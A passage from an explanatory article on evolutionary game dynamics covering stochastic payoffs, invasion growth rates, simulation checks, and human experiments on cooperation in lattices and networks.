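The required noise is large. With a normally distributed factor and $r=4.5$, the factor is negative 41% of the time, and helping then benefits the helper and harms the recipient. The noise is unbiased, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma on average, but not in every draw. Stronger selection lowers the threshold, which falls to 1.4 at $w=1$.

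Other prisoner's dilemmas have an intermediate range of $r$ in which a population of defectors and a mix of cooperators and defectors are both stable. In the study's example, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator loses 1. At $w=0.1$, the equation predicts that defectors win when $r$ is below 3.9 and that a few cooperators can invade when it is above 4.5. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. At $r=4.2$, they die out if they start below about 4% and otherwise settle near 30%. Simulations of 10,000 individuals showed the same three patterns.

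Payoff noise can also keep a rock-paper-scissors population in a stable cycle when losers lose slightly more than winners gain, as mutation did in Mobilia's model. The noise doesn't change the eigenvalues at the even mix, where all three strategies' payoffs are equal and fluctuate together.

### Why the two models disagree

The plant mutant, with relative fitness 1.5 or 0.6, spreads in the 2025 process at a rate of $+0.05$. Each draw of the environment affects only one replacement out of $N$, so gains and losses add up in small steps and the mutant's growth depends on its average relative fitness. Among plants that all die each winter, by contrast, a single dry year affects every mutant at once. Conversely, if cooperators have fitness $e^{w\pi}$ in a population that is replaced all at once, their exponent is $\mathrm E[w\Delta]=-ws$, which does not depend on the noise, so a few cooperators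 die out however much the payoffs vary.

The effect of noise varies even among continuous-time models. Mertikopoulos and Viossat compare their imitation model with two older ones, and the table adds the 2025 equation and the Fermi rule under weak selection to that comparison. The shocks to the two payoffs are independent, with intensities $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ against residents. Each model is scaled so that the payoff gap appears as $c-a$.

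| How payoffs act | Growth rate of a few mutants |
|---|---|
| shocks hit the growth of each type's numbers | $c-a-\frac12\sigma_B^2+\frac12\sigma_A^2$ |
| players learn from accumulated payoffs | $c-a$ |
| players imitate success, shocks hit the shares directly | $c-a-\frac12(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$ |
| one replacement per shock, fitness $e^{w\pi}$ | $c-a+\frac12(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$ |
| one Fermi comparison per shock | $c-a$ |

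In the third row, a resident that does strictly better against itself than mutants do against it resists invasion at every noise level. With enough noise, so does a resident that does worse. Choudhury and Aydinyan (2023), in *Stochastic replicator dynamics*, also derive that a dominated strategy can persist under proportional imitation if the payoff shocks vary enough. The fourth row has the opposite sign, so noise can let mutants invade residents that would resist them in the average game. This result also depends on the shape of the fitness function. If fitness is $1+w\pi$ instead, noise doesn't help a few cooperators in the donation game, because the defectors around them earn exactly zero.

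The running example belongs in the last row. Under the Fermi rule, when mutants are rare, their growth rate is the average of $\tanh(w\Delta/2)$, which has the same sign as the mean gap when shocks are symmetric about their mean. If a cooperator's payoff gap is $+9$ or $-11$ with equal chance instead of a steady $-1$, the rate changes from $-0.050$ to $-0.039$. With asymmetric shocks, the growth rate and the mean gap can have opposite signs, because the hyperbolic tangent levels off and a rare large gain adds little to the average.

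### When the plain test is good enough

For small fluctuations, the mean logarithm is roughly the mutant's average advantage minus half the variance of its relative fitness. For the plants, that gives $0.05-0.101=-0.051$, close to the exact $-0.053$. So the average game gives the right sign when the variance is well below twice the advantage.

Weak selection makes this condition easy to satisfy, since the advantage shrinks in proportion to $w$ and the variance in proportion to $w^2$. Suppose fitness is $1+w\pi$ with $w=0.1$, and residents earn a steady 0 while mutants earn 1 on average. The exponent becomes negative only if the mutants' payoff swings more than 4.6 above and below its average. If the average advantage is only 0.01, a swing of 0.45 is enough. So when the average payoffs are nearly equal, even modest noise is worth a separate calculation.

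Averaging within a generation also raises the exponent, from $-0.053$ with one wet or dry spell to $-0.002$ when each plant's offspring number is the mean over two independent spells, and to $+0.016$ with three. Shocks that affect individuals separately average out across a large population in the same way.

The 2025 equation ignores demographic noise, which requires $w$ to be much larger than $1/\sqrt N$. (The main text prints this inequality the wrong way round; the supplement has it right.) The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the two are equal. Kroumi assumes an infinite population and environments that are independent across generations, and he warns that chance in a finite population may swamp the slow cases. The 2025 study tested shocks with memory. The pattern survived as long as the memory was much shorter than a generation, but when the environment changed far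 more slowly than the strategies, the population followed whatever game was current.

### Noise and networks

Both of these analyses assume that everyone can meet everyone. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) studies random payoffs in a population divided into islands, which has groups but no network of individual neighbours. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* models connected individuals under weak selection, but the players' own strategies determine how the game between them changes, rather than an outside event such as a drought that hits everybody.

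How a shared shock affects an invasion on a network is therefore still an open question. The tie classification is unlikely to carry over unchanged, because it depends on rare mutants hardly ever meeting one another, whereas on a regular network a mutant at the edge of a cluster has one mutant neighbour on average. Fluctuations in $d$ would then matter from the start, instead of only after a tie. Shocks could also differ from place to place, so that a cluster in one place survives a year that wipes out the others.

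## Checking the result by simulation and with human players

No formula covers shared payoff shocks on a network. Existing formulas rest on assumptions, such as weak selection or a network without triangles, that a user's model may violate. Simulation helps in both cases if it measures the same quantity as the theory. A short run started with a few mutants estimates the invasion eigenvalue $\lambda$, and a long run with mutation estimates the stationary distribution.

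### A short run from a few mutants

1. Take $N=10{,}000$ residents and turn 100 of them, chosen at random, into mutants. (In a population of 100, a share of 1% would be a single mutant.)
2. Set $\mu=0$.
3. Update one individual at a time by the model's rule. A generation is $N$ updates.
4. After $T=5$ generations, record the number of mutants.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, and on a random network draw a new network every 100 runs or so. Let $\bar M$ be the average number of mutants over all runs.
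6. Estimate $\lambda$ as $\frac1T\ln\frac{\bar M}{100}$.
7. Repeat everything with $w=0$. The average should come back to 100, within its standard error. If it doesn't, the program has a bug.

Averaging has to come before the logarithm, because a run that ends without mutants has no finite logarithm.

With the running example's rule ($w=0.1$, $s=1$), about 78 of the 100 cooperators should in theory remain after five generations. The standard deviation between runs is about 19, so 100 runs estimate $\lambda=-0.050$ with a standard error of 0.005. Without step 2, mutation at $\mu=0.001$ adds about ten cooperators per generation while selection removes about five, so the average rises to 121 and the program wrongly reports an invasion.

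On a network the mutants also need time to form clusters, so it is safer to estimate $\lambda$ from the growth between generations 5 and 10. Ohtsuki and Nowak, whose settings are used above, counted from the start, which shifts the measured threshold slightly. If some nodes have more neighbours than others, it helps to record the degree-weighted share of mutants as well as their number.

### How many runs?

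Under birth-death or death-birth updating without selection, each scattered mutant is copied about once per generation and replaced about as often. If each of these events changes the number of mutants by one, the variance of that number grows by 2 per mutant per generation. For 100 mutants over five generations, the variance is $2\times100\times5=1{,}000$ and the standard deviation is 32. On a network with $k=3$, the standard deviation is about 25, because a mutant that replaces another mutant doesn't change the count.

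Selection moves the average far less. Let $\Delta$ be the payoff difference between mutants and the residents they compete with. At $w=0.01$ the expected change is $100\times0.01\times5\times\Delta=5\Delta$. The average over $n$ runs has a standard error of $32/\sqrt n$, so to separate the change from zero by $z$ standard errors takes

$$n=\frac{2z^2}{M_0\,T\,w^2\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $M_0$ is the starting number of mutants. For $z=3$:

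| Payoff difference $\Delta$ | Expected change in mutants | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,440 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 36,000 |

A few hundred runs are enough when $\Delta$ is far from zero. Finding the payoff at which a resident stops resisting invasion takes thousands, because $\Delta$ is close to zero there. With the 10,000 runs that Ohtsuki and Nowak used per setting, the standard error is 0.32 mutants, which is low enough to detect payoff differences as small as about 0.2.

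Each run takes $NT$ updates, so the total work is $2z^2/(x_0w^2\Delta^2)$, where $x_0$ is the starting share, and doesn't depend on $N$ or $T$. A population ten times larger with ten times as many mutants needs a tenth of the runs and the same computing time. Doubling $w$ cuts the work by a factor of four but moves the model further from the weak selection that many formulas assume. The Fermi rule needs twice as many runs as the table shows because it accepts only half the proposed changes, which halves both the expected change and the variance. Even so, about seven runs are enough for the running example, where $w$ is ten times larger.

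### A long run with mutation

1. Estimate the relaxation time, from the master equation or from the fixation probabilities. In the running example it is about 11,000 steps.
2. Start half of the runs with all residents and the other half with all mutants.
3. Discard the first five relaxation times. What remains of the starting state's influence is then below 1%.
4. At every later step, add one to the tally of the current state. Divide the tallies by their sum.
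5. Compare the two halves. If their distributions differ by more than the runs within each half differ among themselves, run for longer.

Ichinose and colleagues did the same kind of check, starting from 20% and from 80% cooperators. They used 500 runs of a million steps each, which is 1,000 generations for their networks of 1,000 individuals.

In the running example, the master equation predicts that the population has no cooperators 60% of the time. Correlations in the population's state decay over roughly 2,000 steps, so a run of ten million steps contains about 2,500 independent samples and estimates this fraction to within about one percentage point. That run will almost certainly not reach universal cooperation, which occurs only about once in 200 million steps. Simulation is therefore a poor way to measure how often rare states occur, and with 101 states the exact calculation is also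 faster.

### When simulation and theory disagree

| Cause | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ too small for the run length | each starting state gives its own distribution, with a spike where the run began | run for many relaxation times, or combine fixation probabilities in the two-state chain |
| $\mu$ so large that it hides selection | one hump near an even mix, which hardly moves when $w$ is set to 0 | lower $\mu$; in the short test, set it to 0 |
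| short loops in the network | theory fits random regular networks but not the lattice | trust the simulation, or use a formula that accounts for loops |
| too few mutants | most runs end with none, and a few large counts dominate the average | use a larger population with the same share, or measure $\rho$ instead |
| start outside the basin of attraction | runs end in two different states, and their average matches neither | plot the runs one by one, and try several starting shares |
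| synchronous updating | the count jumps between odd and even rounds, or patterns never settle | update one individual at a time, in random order |

It is easy to start a simulation of a small population with too few mutants. Under the Fermi rule, when a run starts with one neutral mutant, its lineage dies out within five generations 71% of the time.

Synchronous updating can produce behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise have. On a square lattice with an even number of rows and columns, mutants might occupy the black squares of a chessboard pattern and residents the white ones. If everyone copies a random neighbour at the same moment, every square switches strategy in every round, because all its neighbours have the other strategy. If individuals update one at a time, the pattern breaks up almost at once and one strategy eventually takes over.

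The starting state matters more when the copying rule has little randomness. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports simulations on a 13 by 13 lattice in which everyone copies the neighbour with the highest payoff. Cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting state. People who played the same game on the same lattice settled at a level of cooperation that the simulations never produced, so the discrepancy came from the copying rule.

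### How often people copy and how often they explore

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, set out to measure the two parameters these models need, selection intensity and mutation rate. They placed 400 biology students in 25 groups of 16, each on a 4 by 4 lattice whose edges wrap around. The students played 25 rounds for real money, and in each round they made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Apart from a constant €0.10, this is a donation game with $v/s=3$. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer reshuffled them every round.

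The researchers measured exploration in players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as the player, which left no different strategy to copy. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases), and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (45 cases). Both rates are well above the 0.1% mutation rate assumed in the running example and the 3% critical mutation rate for a well-mixed population of 16.

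Copying depended on payoffs, as the Fermi rule assumes. The fitted selection intensity was 1.2, with payoffs in euros. Cooperating with four neighbours cost €0.40 per round, so a cooperator who compared payoffs with a defector in the same surroundings would copy the defector with probability 0.62, against 0.525 in the running example. Traulsen and colleagues warn that formulas for weak selection may not apply at this intensity.

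At the start, 38% of choices did not fit the rule of copying the best-paid neighbour. This share shrank by about 4% per round, to 15% in the last round. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) argues from the 38% that imitation is too simple a model of people. But the 38% probably understates how many choices were not imitation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that the best-paid neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When they reassigned players to random neighbourhoods 10,000 times, the apparent imitation fell only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant.

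With the values from the human experiments, $\mu=0.26$ and $ws=0.48$, universal defection is no longer a rest point of the deterministic equation in the running example, and the only rest point is at 42% cooperators. If exploration declines as fast as the unexplained choices did, the rest point in round 25 is at 29%. This calculation is rough, because it ignores the lattice and because the players compared themselves with more than one neighbour. But it suggests that exploration could sustain a good deal of cooperation in such experiments even without clusters.

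Cooperation started at 70% in the treatment with fixed neighbours and 71% in the one with reshuffled neighbours, then declined in both, with no significant difference between them. Grujić and colleagues fitted three update rules to the data and simulated them. The lattice did not promote cooperation under any of the rules, even in much larger populations.

### Do fixed neighbours help people cooperate?

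A group of 16 is small, and $v/s=3$ is below the theoretical threshold of $k=4$ for death-birth updating. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) avoided both problems in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had 1,229 people play at the same time, 625 on a 25 by 25 lattice and 604 on a network where each person had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. These payoffs don't split into a benefit and a cost, but the theoretical equivalent of $v/s$ for this game is 5.67, which is above 4.

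Cooperation dropped from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds and then slowly fell to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical, although models predict that hubs help cooperators considerably. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas players who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate in that case. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. Neighbours' payoffs, which were shown on the screen, did not predict what a player did next. The comparison between fixed and shuffled neighbours is weaker evidence, because the same people played the shuffled rounds second, after they had learned to expect defection.

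In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) arranged human players on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three players on either side ($k=2$, 4 or 6 neighbours). In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, where $v/s=6$ and $k=2$, cooperation stayed stable over 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were shuffled. The researchers then recruited 1,163 people online to play 15-round games in groups of about 24, with both $v/s$ and $k$ set to 2, 4 or 6. Where $v/s$ exceeded $k$, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game and cooperators clustered together. Where it didn't, cooperation kept falling and no clusters formed. Shuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline even when $v/s>k$.

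Cooperators surrounded by cooperators also explored less when $v/s>k$, switching to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% otherwise. Rand and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 5.1% the threshold for $v/s$ rises from 2 to 3.35 for $k=2$ and from 4 to 4.99 for $k=4$. Their successful treatments still met these thresholds. They suspect that exploration rates were very high in the 2010 experiment because its players correctly judged the game to be bad for cooperation. They object that the 2012 experiment ran each network only once and that its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more.

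Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the rule again. In each of nine sessions, 16 players on a 4 by 4 lattice played 50 rounds of a game with $v/s=5$ and $k=4$. From the 2014 results, they expected 45% to 60% cooperation. Cooperation started at 50%, fell to about 30% within ten rounds and then stayed between 30% and 40%. Defectors earned clearly more than cooperators.

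This looks like a refutation, but a group of 16 is too small for the plain rule $v/s>k$. The exact weak-selection condition for death-birth updating, which corrects for population size, applies to all these designs, at least approximately:

| Experiment | $N$ | $k$ | $v/s$ or equivalent | Threshold for this $N$ | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | fell |
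| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | fell |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | fell |

The online rows pool the treatments with $v/s>k$, as Rand and colleagues did in their tests. With the threshold corrected for group size, the two experiments on small lattices no longer contradict the theory. The experiment on the large lattice still does, unless its players explored much more than those on the rings. Exploration raises all of these thresholds further, so $v/s$ in the online treatment with $k=4$ was barely above the threshold, if at all. Its stability may therefore have another cause.

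Rand and colleagues mention an explanation that doesn't involve copying. When $v>ks$, a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same threshold. In the running example, the rule $v/s>k$ comes from death-birth updating, and under the Fermi rule no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The ring experiments are evidence against a simple Fermi rule with random mutation for these players, but they don't establish that people use death-birth updating.

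Researchers also still disagree about whether people copy success at all. Grujić and Lenaerts showed 80 of their players what their neighbours earned and hid this from the other 64. Players who saw the earnings were more likely to switch to the choice of a neighbour who earned more, and the likelihood rose with the gap in earnings. They also cooperated somewhat less. But in the 2012 experiment, showing payoffs made no detectable difference.

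Recent work has mostly moved away from the plain prisoner's dilemma. Mittal and colleagues used the conditional rules measured in earlier experiments to calculate how much people would cooperate on any network. People would cooperate 28% of the time without influence from neighbours, and their neighbours' influence adds about 7 percentage points. The network's shape makes no difference if players respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate, but if they respond to the number, each additional link per person adds about half a percentage point. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) models exploration that depends on expected payoffs. In its model, exploration can promote cooperation as well as disrupt it.

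Two other sets of experiments with people bear on where newcomers sit and how a convention forms. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, players proposed and accepted or rejected splits of a sum of money. Fairness spread best when people who strongly preferred fair splits occupied the hubs, as one would expect if nodes count in proportion to their degree. *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, from January 2026, had groups of 20, 50 or 100 people agree on hashtags for a news story, either with four fixed neighbours or with everybody. (A rerun of the 2014 ring design with language models as players, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, did not reproduce the human result.)

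### Why these experiments do not test a uniform state

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, 50% to 70% of players cooperated at the start, so the results show how a mixed population changes. In the 2014 study, "stable" means that average cooperation stopped falling. The experiments don't directly test whether a uniform population resists a few newcomers who play another strategy.

Such a population would not stay uniform long enough to be tested. If 16 defectors each switch with probability 0.25, the chance that all of them still defect in the next round is 1%. If 24 cooperators switch at the lowest measured rate, 5.1%, the chance that all of them still cooperate is 28%. In the running example, by contrast, 100 defectors who each update once have a 90% chance of remaining uniform.

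The measured exploration rate is not quite the $\mu$ of the models. In the models, $\mu$ does not depend on payoffs, but people explored less where cooperation had a higher payoff, and a player who defects among cooperators may be seeking the highest payoff rather than exploring at random. The rate also falls as people play. With the 2010 parameters held fixed, the equation settles within a few rounds, but cooperation kept declining for much longer, which suggests that the players' rules were changing during the game. If so, the population never reaches the stationary distribution computed from any one round's parameters.

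A direct test would take a group that has settled on one behaviour, add a few players who follow another, and count how many people adopt the new behaviour. Rand and colleagues propose placing artificial agents with fixed strategies in the network, though to help clusters of cooperators form. The test would need a game in which people rarely explore. In a group of 16 defectors with the 2010 exploration rate, about four players cooperate spontaneously in every round, so nobody could detect the effect of adding one more cooperator.
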